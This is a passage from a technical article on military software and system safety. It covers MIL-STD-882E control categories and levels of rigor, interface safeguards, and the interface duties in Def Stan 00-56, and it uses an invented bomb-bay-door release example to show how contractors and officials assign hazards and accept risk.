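The category also depends on what surrounds the software, so the same release program could be in category 1 on one aircraft and category 3 on another with better protection in the rack. According to the Department of Defense handbook, the scheme is most useful while engineers are deciding which functions to give to software, because they can still reduce its autonomy or separate its critical functions from the rest. The handbook adds that developers often choose software to reduce weight, power use, heat or maintenance when something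 simpler would do the same job and probably cost less to assess.

### From category to required work

A matrix combines the category with the severity of the mishap to give a *software criticality index* from 1 to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

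The index sets the *level of rigor*, meaning the depth and breadth of analysis and testing. It also determines what the programme must record if it skips that work.

| Index | Minimum analysis | Minimum testing | Risk recorded if the work is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
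| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the rating | None | Not a safety matter |

This matrix looks like the risk matrix, but it leaves out how likely a mishap is, and MIL-STD-882E describes it as "not an assessment of risk". An index of 1 means that a software error could do great harm with little to stop it, so engineers must examine the software closely. The software may still be excellent, and Appendix B of the standard warns that a low index number does not make a design unacceptable.

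The entries in the second table are short, and each programme has to turn them into definite tasks. The Department of Defense handbook reproduces the list from a programme with three levels of rigor, each of which includes the tasks of the level below. At the lowest level, engineers trace safety requirements to hazards and write requirements to keep safety-critical interfaces under control at all times. The middle level adds stress, stability and "disaster" tests, and somebody independent witnesses the tests of individual units of code. At the top level, testers deliberately inject faults, and someone other than the developer runs the safety-critical integration tests. The unit tests also aim to exercise nearly every branch in the code. The list names who is responsible for each task, which makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else did it. (Software that learns its behaviour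 from data needs different tasks, since reading the code reveals little about what it will do.)

If the program has not specified or finished the work, the program manager receives a report of the resulting contribution to risk, rated at the level in the last column. The manager then documents whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal risk assessment for the authority who can accept a risk of that level.

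"High" here means that nobody has done the checking, not that anyone expects the software to fail. The rule is still sensible because a programme cannot drop the code analysis to save money unless somebody senior signs for the omission.

The labels can vary locally. At its Arnold test centre, the Department of the Air Force labels the control categories A to E and treats a Serious software risk as High.

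### Rating a defect that the work reveals

An optional table in Appendix B of MIL-STD-882E rates defects that engineers find during the required work by how many safeguards remain to prevent a mishap. For a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, the risk is High if no independent interlock remains, Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain.

Counting barriers is easier than estimating a probability, and it directs attention to the interfaces where the barriers are. But the results do not always agree with the ordinary risk matrix, which never rates a Catastrophic mishap below Medium unless the designers have eliminated the hazard. The table also rates a defect that leads directly to a Negligible mishap as Serious, while the ordinary matrix never rates such a mishap above Medium. They differ partly because the table rates only the software's contribution.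 A programme that uses both should record the two ratings separately.

### The release command in three designs

The bay-door example shows how the scheme works. The severity is Catastrophic throughout, and all three designs are invented.

**Software alone releases the store.** The stores computer sends the command, and the rack releases the store. If the command is wrong, nothing can stop the release. This arrangement is category 1 and index 1.

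**An independent device can stop the release.** Each door now has a mechanical lock that holds it open, and a switch on the lock completes the rack's electrical circuit. If either door is not locked open, the circuit is broken and a release command has no effect. The stores computer can request that the doors be locked but cannot unlock them, and they stay locked until a switch in the rack detects that the store has gone. If the computer could also unlock the doors, one software error could both drop the store and let a door close on it. This design is category 2, but the index is still 1.

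**The software needs separate consent, with redundant protection.** Each door has two locks, either of which can hold it, and each lock has its own switch and wiring. The rack's circuit also runs through two cockpit switches, a master arm switch and a consent switch that the pilot must hold down. The software can request a release but cannot complete one. The cockpit switches guard against one hazardous condition, an unwanted release, and the locks guard against the other, a release with a door in the way. This design puts the software in category 3, with an index of 2.

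| Design | Category | Index | Analysis of code required? | Risk if the work is missing | Risk from the timing fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1 | 1 | Yes | High | High |
| One independent device | 2 | 1 | Yes | High | Serious |
| Separate consent and redundant protection | 3 | 2 | No | Serious | Medium |

The last column uses the Appendix B count for the original fault, in which the computer acts on an out-of-date door report. The two cockpit switches do not count in the third design because a pilot who wants to release the store will have both on. Only the two sets of locks can then prevent the collision.

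The extra hardware changes the required work very little. The first set of locks does not lower the index, and the third design is exempt only from the minimum requirement to analyse the code. The locks are meant to prevent a collision, and the last column shows that benefit. For a Critical mishap, the three designs would have indices of 1, 2 and 3, so safeguards lower the index more when the possible harm is smaller.

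### Safeguards that can justify a lower category

An analyst who claims category 2 or 3 must show that the protection still works when the software fails. Military guidance includes a set of interface safeguards for this purpose.

The best-known example for aircraft is in MIL-STD-1760, the US standard for the electrical connection between an aircraft and the stores it carries. Commands travel to the store as digital messages on a data bus, while a signal called *release consent* has its own wire. The consent signal allows the store to act on safety-critical commands from the bus but does not release or fire anything itself, so a stray message alone should have no effect. Within the messages, "critical control" words specify the action, and a "critical authority" word contains a check code calculated from them. If noise changes a command in transit, the code no longer matches and the store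 should reject the message. A rack could use the same arrangement.

A second wire helps only if its signal is controlled independently of the release message. If the stores computer switches on the consent signal in the same routine that composes the release message, one error can produce both. *Software Systems Safety Design Guidelines and Recommendations* (Brown, 1989), a US Navy report, requires at least two independent functions to control anything potentially catastrophic or critical. Where an external device needs two signals, such as "arm" and "fire", the report prohibits generating them from the same register or port, or with a single processor command.

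Brown also forbids using a plain 1 and 0 for "armed" and "safe". Each state needs its own pattern of at least four bits, and an error in one or two bits must not turn "safe" into "armed". The one-bit door report would benefit from this rule. If 1001 meant "open" and 0110 meant "not open", all four bits would have to change for one to become the other. The computer could reject 14 of the 16 possible patterns, including the 0000 or 1111 that a dead or stuck wire would produce. This would fill the empty row for obviously wrong values in the door report's guide-word table.

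The Department of Defense handbook adds checks on content and time. Software must verify a message before using anything in it, and must check that inputs and their timing are reasonable before it performs a safety-critical function. Real-time programs must also make sure data is still valid, for example with a "senescence check" on its age. A live device must never mistakenly identify itself as a simulator, a rule that addresses part of the problem in Pereira and colleagues' launch example.

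None of these safeguards covers every fault, and the gaps matter when an analyst argues for a category.

| Safeguard | Fault it can stop | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check code on the command | Noise alters the message | The computer correctly encodes a command that it should not have sent |
| Distinct patterns for "open" and "not open" | A wire sticks or a bit flips | The report was true when sent but is now out of date |
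| Two signals from separate ports | One port fails | One program wrongly decides to send both |
| Limit on the age of a report | Reports stop or arrive late | A door starts to close just after the check |
| Consent on a separate wire | A stray command arrives on the data bus | The person or device giving consent relies on the same wrong report |

A safeguard therefore justifies a lower category only for the hazardous conditions it covers. Check codes and bit patterns make the data more reliable, but they do not reduce the software's authority. A design with only these measures would stay in category 1.

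NATO has its own handbook for munitions, *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016), usually called AOP-52. Its chapter on design requirements has the same eight interface headings as the US handbook, including data transfer messages, external functions and checks on whether inputs are reasonable. MIL-STD-882E refers readers to both handbooks for help with software analysis. Brown's warning applies to all such lists: following them gives no assurance that a system is safe, and engineers should adapt each rule to the system and follow its intent rather than its wording.

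### When a human approval counts as independent

The easiest way to claim category 3 is to require a person to approve the command, but approval protects against a fault only if the person can notice the fault and has a real chance to stop the result. MIL-STD-882E does not define the "control entity" that must complete the command, and a pilot pressing a consent button seems to fit. The Appendix B table also counts a human action alongside an interlock.

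In the original bay-door design, the doors send their report to the stores computer, which passes it to the mission computer, which displays it in the cockpit. A pilot who checks the display before consenting is reading the same out-of-date report that the software used. As an invented example, suppose the software sends a wrong release command once in 10,000 releases. If the pilot had a separate view of the doors and still approved one wrong command in 100, a wrong release would happen once in a million releases. A pilot who relies on the shared report will approve nearly every wrong command, so the rate will stay close to one in 10,000, even though the consent button is the same.

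To address part of this problem, the Department of Defense handbook recommends that, where practicable, a device that does not use software, such as an altimeter with a mechanical needle, duplicate safety-critical display data. A lamp wired directly to the door locks would give the pilot a similar backup. The display software must also be categorised separately. If the pilot has to act immediately on what it displays to prevent a mishap, it belongs in category 2, so adding an approval step can create more software to analyse.

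Approval also cannot prevent a hazard that develops faster than the operator can react. Nobody can see a door start to move and withdraw consent within 0.3 seconds. In such cases, the handbook requires the software to return the system to a safe state and report the failure. Approval can also come too early, because consent that stays on after the pilot has approved one release covers later commands that the pilot has never considered. Requiring the pilot to hold the switch down avoids this.

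The route the approval takes is just as important. If the consent button sends a message through the stores computer, the approval depends on the software it is meant to check. That software could lose the consent, repeat an old one or act as though consent had arrived when it hadn't. A wire directly from the button to the rack prevents these errors.

The handbook and Brown both call for two or more distinct operator actions before any potentially hazardous function. This protects well against a slip of the hand but only weakly against a false belief, because a pilot who wrongly thinks that the doors are open will perform both actions. A second person helps only if that person has separate information. The handbook's "Two Person Rule" requires two people to know each software module thoroughly and has nothing to do with approving a launch.

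Many approvals will fail at least one of these strict conditions but may still be worth having. The consent switch in the third design, for example, prevents a release that the pilot does not want, and the analyst should credit it only with that.

### Old software in a new system of systems

The category depends on the software's surroundings, so it can go out of date even if nobody changes the code. Under paragraph 4.4.1 a of MIL-STD-882E, when older software functions become part of a system of systems, engineers should re-evaluate all the control categories and examine the old functions at both their functional and physical interfaces.

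The drone in the convoy example could be such a case. Suppose its position software originally fed a map that officers consulted for general awareness. The analysts put the software in category 4, which for a Catastrophic mishap gives an index of 3, and the developer analysed its requirements and architecture. Years later, another programme connects the drone to the attack aircraft. The crew must now call off an attack at once if the display shows the convoy in the danger area, and a late report could let the attack go ahead. This use puts the same software in category 2, with an index of 1. Nobody has analysed its design or code for safety, and until that is done, the new programme has to record a High risk.

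That result is unwelcome to a program manager who expected the old software to cost nothing. Some programs avoid it by calling software "safety-critical" only if its failure alone can cause the mishap. The Department of Defense handbook advises against this definition because the larger system may have a single point of failure that the local system lacks. According to the handbook, joint-service review boards often reject the definition for that reason.

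The re-rating rule uses "should", although it is in the mandatory part of the standard. By contrast, paragraph 4.3.8 requires the program office to have procedures, after a system enters service, to make sure that the people managing risk know about changes, including changes to interfaces. Even so, the drone's program office may never learn what another program has connected to its data. Task 209 is the analysis most likely to reveal the connection. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide for buyers and developers, lists that task as one that "may be required" where applicable, but recommends Tasks 204 and 205 without that qualification.

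### Coarse categories and thin evidence

The categories are broad, and their wording leaves gaps. Software whose commands need separate consent but have only one protective device falls short of category 3, so it goes in category 2 along with software that needs no consent. The notes to category 2 are written for moderately complex software with no parallel processing or few interfaces, which makes a complicated program with a good safety device hard to place. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term that MIL-STD-882E uses only for Marginal and Negligible mishaps, yet the matrix gives category 4 an index for Catastrophic ones.

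The small number of categories can be defended on the grounds that the scheme is meant for allocating effort and that nobody could support finer distinctions early in a design. Programmes can also get approval for their own versions of the tables, although Appendix B advises that these should require at least as much work as the original. Neither point excuses the loose definitions, which a revision could fix.

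According to a 2017 briefing published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, programmes typically copied the level-of-rigor table into their safety plans without identifying the evidence that each task should produce. Newcomers also struggled to find what they needed in the joint handbook, which runs to 344 pages. One of the handbook's task lists was deliberately vague to discourage copying, which may have made the handbook harder for newcomers to use.

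The services responded with the implementation guide, first released in 2016. It divides the work into 13 tasks with inputs and products and includes a table of preferred activities. A programme can tailor the table if the buyer and the developer approve. After a review by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities revised the part on analysing code. The guide should make it easier to see whether a programme has done the work, but it does not show whether the work prevents accidents.

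There is little evidence on whether treating software more rigorously prevents mishaps. The Department of Defense handbook says each task should make a software-caused mishap less likely, but that the reduction "remains a qualitative engineering judgment". MIL-STD-882E describes the benefit mainly as confidence that the software will perform as specified. Accident records would be hard to use as a test because serious accidents are rare, and the software that gets the most rigorous treatment also controls the most dangerous equipment. That software could have a worse record than other software even if the extra work helped a great deal.

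Code analysis and testing may not reveal an interface hazard. In the bay-door example, the software does exactly what its specification requires, and these checks may only confirm that it does. The handbook gives another example, in which a function passes every assurance check from end to end but still starts a hazard because of its interface with a hardware sensor. Both the handbook and MIL-STD-882E therefore require hazard analysis as well as rigor. For an interface hazard, requirements analysis is probably the most valuable part of that rigor, provided that the analyst compares the requirements with how the hardware behaves, such as how fast the bay doors move.

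## What Def Stan 00-56 requires at interfaces

An analyst needs facts from two companies to compare a software requirement with the speed of a bay door. Def Stan 00-56 requires each company to record what it assumes about connecting products and what other companies may assume about its own. The analyst can then check whether these statements agree.

The standard has two parts, both dated 14 October 2023. Part 1 (Issue 8) contains the requirements, and Part 2 (Issue 6) contains the guidance. A standards retailer's catalogue lists both as the latest editions.

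### From critical software to whole systems

Geary (1991), in *Safety Management*, traces the standard to 1989, when the ministry was preparing a standard for safety-critical software and needed a way to decide which software was safety-critical. Geary argued that software is only a component and the danger lies in the system, so analysts cannot find the critical components by studying each one in isolation.

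The Ministry of Defence published an interim version of Def Stan 00-56 in April 1991 and the full standard in December 1996. Issue 4, published in 2007, covered interfaces in three short paragraphs. It required contractors to plan how to manage interfaces, supply the information that other organisations needed, and record their own dependencies on others. It did not require them to record what others could assume about their products.

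Issue 4 had one useful rule that Issue 8 lacks. A contractor that found a hazard outside its control had to log it and notify the ministry. The contractor could close the entry only when the ministry or the hazard's owner confirmed that the risk was low enough.

By 2015 the standard distinguished between what a contractor supplies and what it must analyse. *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from DE&S, the ministry's purchasing organisation, announced that edition as Issue 6. The main change in 2023 was to replace "should" with "shall" throughout the requirements, so that contractors could no longer treat them as advice.

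### Scope of supply and scope of analysis

The *scope of supply* is what the contractor delivers, including information. The *scope of analysis* is the depth and coverage of the contractor's safety work, which can be wider or narrower than the scope of supply. The Ministry of Defence sets out three levels.

| Level | What the contractor analyses | Bay-door example |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced | Only parts or aspects of what it supplies | The door maker analyses only the maintenance of the doors |
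| Full | Everything it supplies, including interfaces to other products | The door maker also analyses the position report |
| Enhanced | More than it supplies | The integrator analyses the doors, the stores computer and an older rack that it did not build |

Clause 9.1.1 requires a contractor to identify all hazards only "within the scope of analysis", so a door maker with a reduced scope could comply without considering that a store might hit a door. Clause 9.7.1 does require contractors to look for failure modes that might contribute to a hazard in a neighbouring product. But the standard defines a failure mode as an unintended behaviour, and the doors report every 0.5 seconds by design, so the clause does not cover that reporting interval.

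The two parts of the standard describe the "full" level differently. Part 1 includes interfaces to other products, which the 2015 edition did not mention. Part 2 covers the product and "safety-relevant ancillary material", such as operating procedures, but not interfaces. A contract that requires a full analysis should therefore name the interfaces.

The Ministry of Defence proposes a level when it invites bids, and a later change may require a contract amendment. Getting the scope right early is cheaper. Under *JSP815 Element 7* (2026), part of the ministry's current safety policy, officials should consult stakeholders about interfaces with other capabilities before the concept phase begins.

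### The duties in clause 7

Clause 7 exists because the ministry usually needs several contracts to deliver one capability.

**Organisational interfaces (7.1).** The contractor must identify everyone relevant to safety, including operators and the people responsible for neighbouring products, cooperate with them, and communicate accurately and in good time. Its safety management plan must name them and explain how the contractor will deal with them. Where several organisations run their own safety management systems, clause 4.1.10 requires the plan to explain how they will resolve differences in method and terminology. For the bay doors, these differences could include what each company means by "open".

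**Technical interfaces (7.2).** The contractor must keep three records:

- *What others need*: all the assumptions and information necessary for safe integration or operation with other products (7.2.1).
- *What it assumes about its neighbours*, whether they already exist or are only planned (7.2.2).
- *What others may assume about its product* (7.2.3).

It must also manage the interfaces of each element that can operate in a system of systems (7.2.4). According to the accompanying note, considering only one possible configuration should be avoided because it would limit how the armed forces could later combine the equipment.

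**Interacting systems (7.3).** The contractor must assess the information it receives from the ministry and other contractors, and take steps to resolve any inconsistent assumptions (7.3.1). It must then reconcile the assumptions at its boundaries so that the systems operate safely together (7.3.2). If one product is already in service and hard to redesign, the product still in development may have to change, even if its supplier did nothing wrong. The ministry must agree to such changes because they may go beyond one contractor's responsibility.

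The standard refers to both "interfacing" and "interacting" products but does not define the difference. It seems safest to count products as interacting if they can affect each other by any route, designed or not. This would include a bay door and the store that falls past it.

### A mismatch over door reports

The records support what computer scientists call *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which a supplier guarantees some behaviour provided its neighbours behave in a certain way. Suppose the two suppliers in the bay-door example have recorded the following.

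| Supplier | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | The 28-volt supply stays on | The stores computer's latest report is never more than 0.5 seconds old |
| Stores computer | The latest report is never more than 0.1 seconds old | It never commands a release that would let a store hit a door |

Let g be the greatest age that the door supplier guarantees and a the greatest age that the computer supplier assumes. The statements fit together only if

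g ≤ a.

Here g is 0.5 and a is 0.1, so they are incompatible. The computer supplier therefore no longer has grounds for saying that no store will hit a door, although this does not prove that one will. If g were 0.1 and a were 0.5, nothing would need fixing.

Testing each product separately might not reveal the problem, because the computer supplier would probably test with a simulator that sends a report every 0.1 seconds, as it expects the real doors to do.

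Once somebody finds the mismatch, the doors could be changed to report every 0.1 seconds. If they are already in service, the computer supplier could design for older reports, for instance by requiring a lock that holds the doors open. If neither the doors nor the computer can change in time for the next flight, the ministry could forbid crews to close the doors around the time of a release. This safeguard is weak and should last only until the engineers have a better one.

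### Where each statement goes and who reads it

Each supplier keeps an *information set* containing everything from the design and analysis that bears on safety. It must be complete enough for someone else to review and repeat the work. Few readers could use all of it, so the Ministry of Defence defines three shorter documents.

| Document | Main reader | Bay-door content |
|---|---|---|
| Information set safety summary | Integrators and suppliers of neighbouring products | The 0.5-second guarantee or the 0.1-second assumption |
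| Safety case report | Officials accountable for safety during the purchase | The argument that releases are safe after the fix |
| Command summary | The commanding officer or manager who runs the risk in service | Any restriction on closing the doors |

The door supplier records its 0.5-second guarantee under clause 7.2.3 and repeats it in its information set safety summary. The computer supplier does the same with its 0.1-second assumption under clause 7.2.2. The integrator reads both summaries and should see the conflict. Clause 7.3 does not specify where to record the resolution, but the hazard log is the obvious place. Both suppliers should also correct their summaries.

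The information set safety summary is mainly for products whose supplier doesn't know enough about their use to judge the risk to life. Part 2 gives the example of a commercial winch. The maker can describe the danger of trapped hands, how the winch can stick, and its load limits. But only someone who knows that the winch will lower a lifeboat can judge the risk and decide whether it needs a guard.

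A hazard that is trivial in one aircraft may be serious in another, so the summary includes matters that the safety case report may leave out, such as low-risk hazards, currently unused functions and foreseeable misuse.

The command summary describes the limits of safe use, the main risks, and what to do in an emergency. It should also help a commander who has to use the equipment outside its design limits or as part of a system of systems. Part 2 sensibly says that commanders need not receive the full safety case, but it also calls for the summary to include every assumption in that case. For a complex aircraft the list could be very long, and a commander might miss the few assumptions that matter on a given day.

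Safety information may also fail to reach those who need it. Clause 5.5.7 requires a contractor to pass on safety information that others need, but only to the ministry, regulators and organisations identified in the contract. If the door contract doesn't name the computer supplier, the 0.5-second figure may reach officials but not the supplier.

### Harm from normal functions

Clause 9.1.6 requires contractors to consider harm from normal functions when they identify hazards, and clause 9.7.11 repeats this requirement for failure modes. The requirement is needed because the definition of a failure mode does not cover such harm. In a note, the Ministry of Defence explains that a function that is harmless in one setting can become hazardous in another.

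The standard doesn't prescribe a method, but the records in clause 7.2 suggest one. For each guarantee, the analyst can assume the neighbour only just meets it and work out what happens. A door report that is 0.5 seconds old meets the guarantee, but by then a closing door has been in the store's path for 0.2 seconds. This method is more likely to expose the hazard than asking how the doors could fail.

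### Uncertain data from artificial intelligence

Note 7 to clause 7.2 covers systems, such as autonomous ones, that pass uncertain data to neighbouring systems. Its example is a neighbouring system that uses artificial intelligence and passes on probabilistic data. The only stated effect is more emphasis on the command summary.

Suppose a camera and an image classifier replace the door sensor and report the probability that the doors are open. The stores computer allows a release if the probability is at least 0.99. Even if the probabilities are accurate, the doors will not be open in one in a hundred of the cases the classifier puts at 0.99. Waiting for three such reports would cut the error rate to one in a million only if the errors were independent, and frost on the lens could make all three reports wrong.

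A useful guarantee would have to state how often reports at each probability are correct, in what conditions, and whether errors tend to occur together. A warning to the commander against relying on the camera in freezing weather belongs in the command summary. But the integrator needs the detailed figures while the design can still change, so they belong in the information set safety summary as well. The note doesn't explain this, so contractors have to work it out themselves.

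### Comparison with the American approach

The ministry accepts MIL-STD-882E as a way to meet much of Def Stan 00-56, and an annex to Part 2 lists what a contractor must add. Following MIL-STD-882E should produce much of the evidence for a safety case but not the case itself, so the contractor must add a structured argument to the Task 301 report. It must also write a command summary, rework the risk matrix around risk to life, and provide an information set safety summary that describes the safety aspects of interfaces with interacting systems.

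The annex suggests basing that summary on the American core requirements and Task 205. This is a slightly odd choice when the interface is with a separate system, because Task 209 covers those interfaces. A contractor would do well to use both tasks.

The two approaches are likely to catch different hazards.

| Hazard | Def Stan 00-56 | MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier assumes fresher data than the other provides | Should be found if both record their figures | Found if the contract includes Task 205 and the analyst compares the timings |
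| A later buyer fits the doors to a different aircraft | The summary gives the buyer the doors' limits | No task requires a record of what future integrators may assume |
| Small delays add up across several systems | Easy to miss, because each pair of statements can match | Task 209 looks for hazards that exist only in the combination |
| A safeguard creates a new hazard | No specific prompt in clause 7 or 9 | Task 205 has a specific prompt |
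| A store wrecks a door but endangers nobody | Outside the standard's concern with risk to life | Counts as a mishap |

The convoy example shows the difference most clearly. Each link keeps to its agreed 4-second limit, so a check of every pair would find nothing wrong. The hazard would appear in the British records if the aircraft's supplier wrote down the greatest *total* age it could accept, which is about 6.7 seconds (the time in which the convoy uses up its 100-metre margin). Clause 7.3.2 arguably requires somebody to check this, since its aim is the safe operation of the whole, but it gives no procedure.

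The American tasks give analysts more guidance on where to look, provided that the contract includes them. The British clauses are better at making suppliers disclose facts that an analyst elsewhere will need. A British contract can use both, and a contract for a complex purchase probably should.

### Unstated assumptions and tailoring

The ministry concedes in a note to clause 7.2 that "Such a scheme will not be infallible" and that contractors can only partly anticipate how others will use their products. The aim is to limit the risk without overburdening them. This is reasonable, but it understates the problem that people cannot record assumptions they don't know they are making.

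Suppose the computer supplier chose 0.1 seconds because a closing door takes 0.3 seconds to reach the store's path and its engineers expected the rack to push the store clear in just under 0.2 seconds. Every rack they had worked with did so, and nobody wrote the assumption down. This rack releases the store without pushing it, and the store takes 0.45 seconds to fall clear. The door supplier agrees to report every 0.1 seconds, so the records now match. But in the worst case the store is clear only 0.55 seconds after the door starts to move, which is 0.25 seconds too late. Resolving the recorded mismatch might increase the danger, because everyone would believe that the problem was solved. The integrator can look for such assumptions by asking each supplier how it arrived at its figures and which changes in a neighbouring product would make them wrong.

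The other main weakness is *tailoring*, in which the ministry changes or removes clauses to suit a contract. Part 2 marks each clause as mandatory, partly tailorable or wholly tailorable. The clauses that matter most at interfaces are marked as follows.

| Mandatory | Tailorable |
|---|---|
| Cooperate with organisations named in the plan (7.1.1) | Define the product's boundaries and known neighbours (5.7.2) |
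| Keep the three records (7.2.1 to 7.2.3) | Identify everyone relevant to safety (7.1.2) |
| Assess others' information and take steps to resolve inconsistencies (7.3.1) | Reconcile assumptions so that the whole operates safely (7.3.2) |
| | Consider harm from normal functions (9.1.6 and 9.7.11) |

The mandatory duties depend on the tailorable ones. A contractor must record its assumptions about known neighbours, but if the ministry waives clauses 5.7.2 and 7.1.2, the contractor may not have to identify its neighbours. If the ministry also waives the clauses on normal functions, a contractor can meet the remaining requirements and still miss the bay-door hazard. Even a mandatory clause can change if there is a "robust, justified reason".

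A standard that covers both winches and warships needs some tailoring. A maintenance-only contract is unlikely to need all the design clauses, and the ministry can also use tailoring to add requirements. But the protection against careless removal is weaker than it was. Issue 4 required that a clause be removed by agreement only if this would not harm safety or the evidence for it. Issue 8 puts this test in a note and applies it to removals beyond those the ministry has already chosen, although Part 2 says that small waivers must be justifiable. A better rule would require every waiver of an interface clause to name the organisation that will do the work instead.

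Def Stan 00-56 also binds only contractors, and the ministry states in Part 1 that the standard cannot place requirements on the ministry. But a new product often has to interface with older equipment that the ministry already owns. If nobody recorded how old that equipment's data can be, a contractor can record its own assumption but has nothing to check it against.

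## Who is responsible for a hazard between two organisations

After a conflict between two contractors' assumptions is found, someone still has to determine who is responsible for dealing with it. One organisation may have to keep the hazard log entry, another to change its design, and a government official to accept any remaining risk. The same question arises between the developer of an AI model and a company that deploys it.

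### How interface hazards lose their owners

In the bay-door example, the door maker and the software firm have both met their contracts, so neither owes the customer any more work. A lock would remove most of the danger, but the door maker would have to design and test it to guard against what it sees as a fault in the software firm's program. The software firm could likewise object that changing its code would mean working around a fault in the door. A customer who wants either change will probably have to pay for it.

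A log entry can appear to assign an action without making any one organisation responsible for it. The action field in log entry BAY-01 reads "Integrator, with the door maker and the software firm", so each of the three could wait for the other two. A better entry would name one person at the integrator and list the two firms as contributors.

The mandatory core of MIL-STD-882E doesn't require the log to name who must act. Under paragraph 4.3.1, the log must cover hazards, mishaps, risk ratings, safeguards, status, verification and risk acceptances. The optional Task 101 adds the "acting person(s)". Under Task 106 of the 1993 edition, MIL-STD-882C, the log also had to name the organisational unit responsible, and an entry closed only when the buying office signed to accept the risk.

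### Prime, associate and subcontractors

A *prime contractor* works directly for the government and hires *subcontractors*. If the door maker and the software firm are both subcontractors of the aircraft's integrator, the integrator can order a change and pay for it. *Associate contractors* each have their own contract with the government, so none can give orders to another, and responsibility for interface hazards between them is the hardest to assign.

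Under Task 103 of the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882C, the government named one contractor as safety integrator. The integrator wrote a plan showing where authority and responsibility passed from one company to another, and what data each associate contractor had to supply, in what format and by when. It analysed the interfaces between the associates' products and settled their disagreements over safety, taking any it couldn't settle to the government. It also had to report in writing any associate it believed had failed to meet its contract, and send the associate a copy.

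The integrator had to coordinate but could not compel anyone to cooperate. Associates owed it data and support only "to the extent specified in the contract", so it had to ask the government to write matching duties into their contracts.

MIL-STD-882E has no equivalent task, and its Task 103 covers a general hazard management plan. Much of the old content is now in paragraph 102.2.3 c, which lists 11 procedures that a contractor's safety plan must describe.

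| Question | MIL-STD-882C, Task 103 | MIL-STD-882E, Task 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Who integrates the safety work? | A contractor that the government must name | The plan defines each company's role |
| How do contractors share analyses? | The integrator sets content, format and dates | The plan defines the "safety interfaces" between companies |
| Where do they meet? | Technical meetings and safety groups, as needed | Working groups with a representative from each company |
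| Who settles disputes? | The integrator, then the government | The plan describes a procedure |
| Who puts safeguards in place? | Not covered in this task | The plan describes how the contractor allocates the job |

The last row is an improvement, because clear responsibility for an interface hazard matters most in allocating safeguards. But the newer text is weaker on disputes. A plan that one associate writes cannot bind another associate, and Task 102 doesn't require the government to name an integrator or decide a deadlock. A buyer who uses Task 102 should add both requirements.

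Requirements also have to reach the companies that make the parts. Contractors call this *flow-down*. The core of MIL-STD-882E requires it for subcontractors, vendors and suppliers. Task 101 adds associate contractors, and has the contractor define the hazard analyses, risk data and test evidence that each company must produce. A subcontract that only requires the door maker to follow MIL-STD-882E may not entitle the integrator to the door's closing time, so the subcontract should specify that figure explicitly.

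### Associate agreements and government equipment

Associates can fill part of the gap with an *associate contractor agreement*, which typically sets out what information they will exchange and how they will protect each other's commercial secrets and take part in joint meetings. The government often requires such an agreement without being a party to it. Under a common contract clause, a contractor that fails to resolve a disagreement with an associate must still fulfil its own contract. An agreement would therefore help the software firm get the closing time, but it would not normally oblige the door maker to fit a lock.

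The customer is also a supplier when a system includes *government-furnished equipment*. Suppose the government provides an older release rack from its own stocks, and the integrator finds that the rack lets a store fall too slowly. The integrator did not choose the rack and may have no right to alter it. Under Task 102, the integrator's plan must still explain how it will manage and track hazards involving such equipment, and the government must identify the interfacing hardware and software it provides. A named person in the buying office should then be responsible for the rack's side of the interface, because no company can take on that role.

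British bidders have a similar problem. In the notes to Def Stan 00-56, the Ministry of Defence accepts that a bidder may not have been able to assess government-furnished equipment when it drafts its safety plan, and that substantial work may remain for the contract negotiations. Such a bidder has to price the interface before it knows enough about the equipment.

### Which American official may accept the risk

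Contractors can rate and reduce a risk, but only a government official may accept it. The US Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering in defence programmes, specifies which official may accept each level of risk.

| Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|
| High | The head of buying for the service or agency, or for the whole department |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
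| Medium or Low | The program manager |

MIL-STD-882E requires a user representative to agree to Serious and High risks, and that representative must be equivalent in rank to the official who accepts the risk. This makes it harder for the official to use seniority to overrule the person who speaks for the crews.

The middle title is changing from program executive officer to portfolio acquisition executive. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the change in November 2025. The Air Force redesignated all of its program executive officers on 4 July 2026. According to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), the two titles now mean the same thing in the service's process model. A Serious risk on an Air Force programme therefore presumably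 goes to the portfolio acquisition executive, although the notice concerns buying authority in general, not safety.

For joint programmes, the US Department of Defense makes the lead service or agency responsible for accepting the risk. The system safety part of the instruction has no matching rule for two separate programmes that connect their systems. If each program manager logs only the causes on their own side, the hazard can be rated too low.

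Suppose a Catastrophic collision has a probability of 1.6 in a million over the life of an aircraft, half from causes in one programme and half from causes in the other. On the example bands in MIL-STD-882E, 1.6 in a million is Remote, so the risk is Serious and accepting it requires a senior official and the user representative. Each half is 0.8 in a million, which is Improbable, so each programme logs a Medium risk. The two program managers can then accept the whole hazard between them without anyone more senior having to see it. The remedy is to record every cause of the hazard in a single entry and accept the risk once.

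The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022) warns project teams of a related error. The national limits on an individual's risk cover all sources of danger over a whole working year, so each project should use only a share of them. Two projects that each used the full limit could together expose the same crew to twice that limit.

### British contractors and accountable people

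Under Def Stan 00-56, a contractor identifies hazards, reduces them and supplies evidence. Only an *accountable person* nominated by the ministry can judge that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

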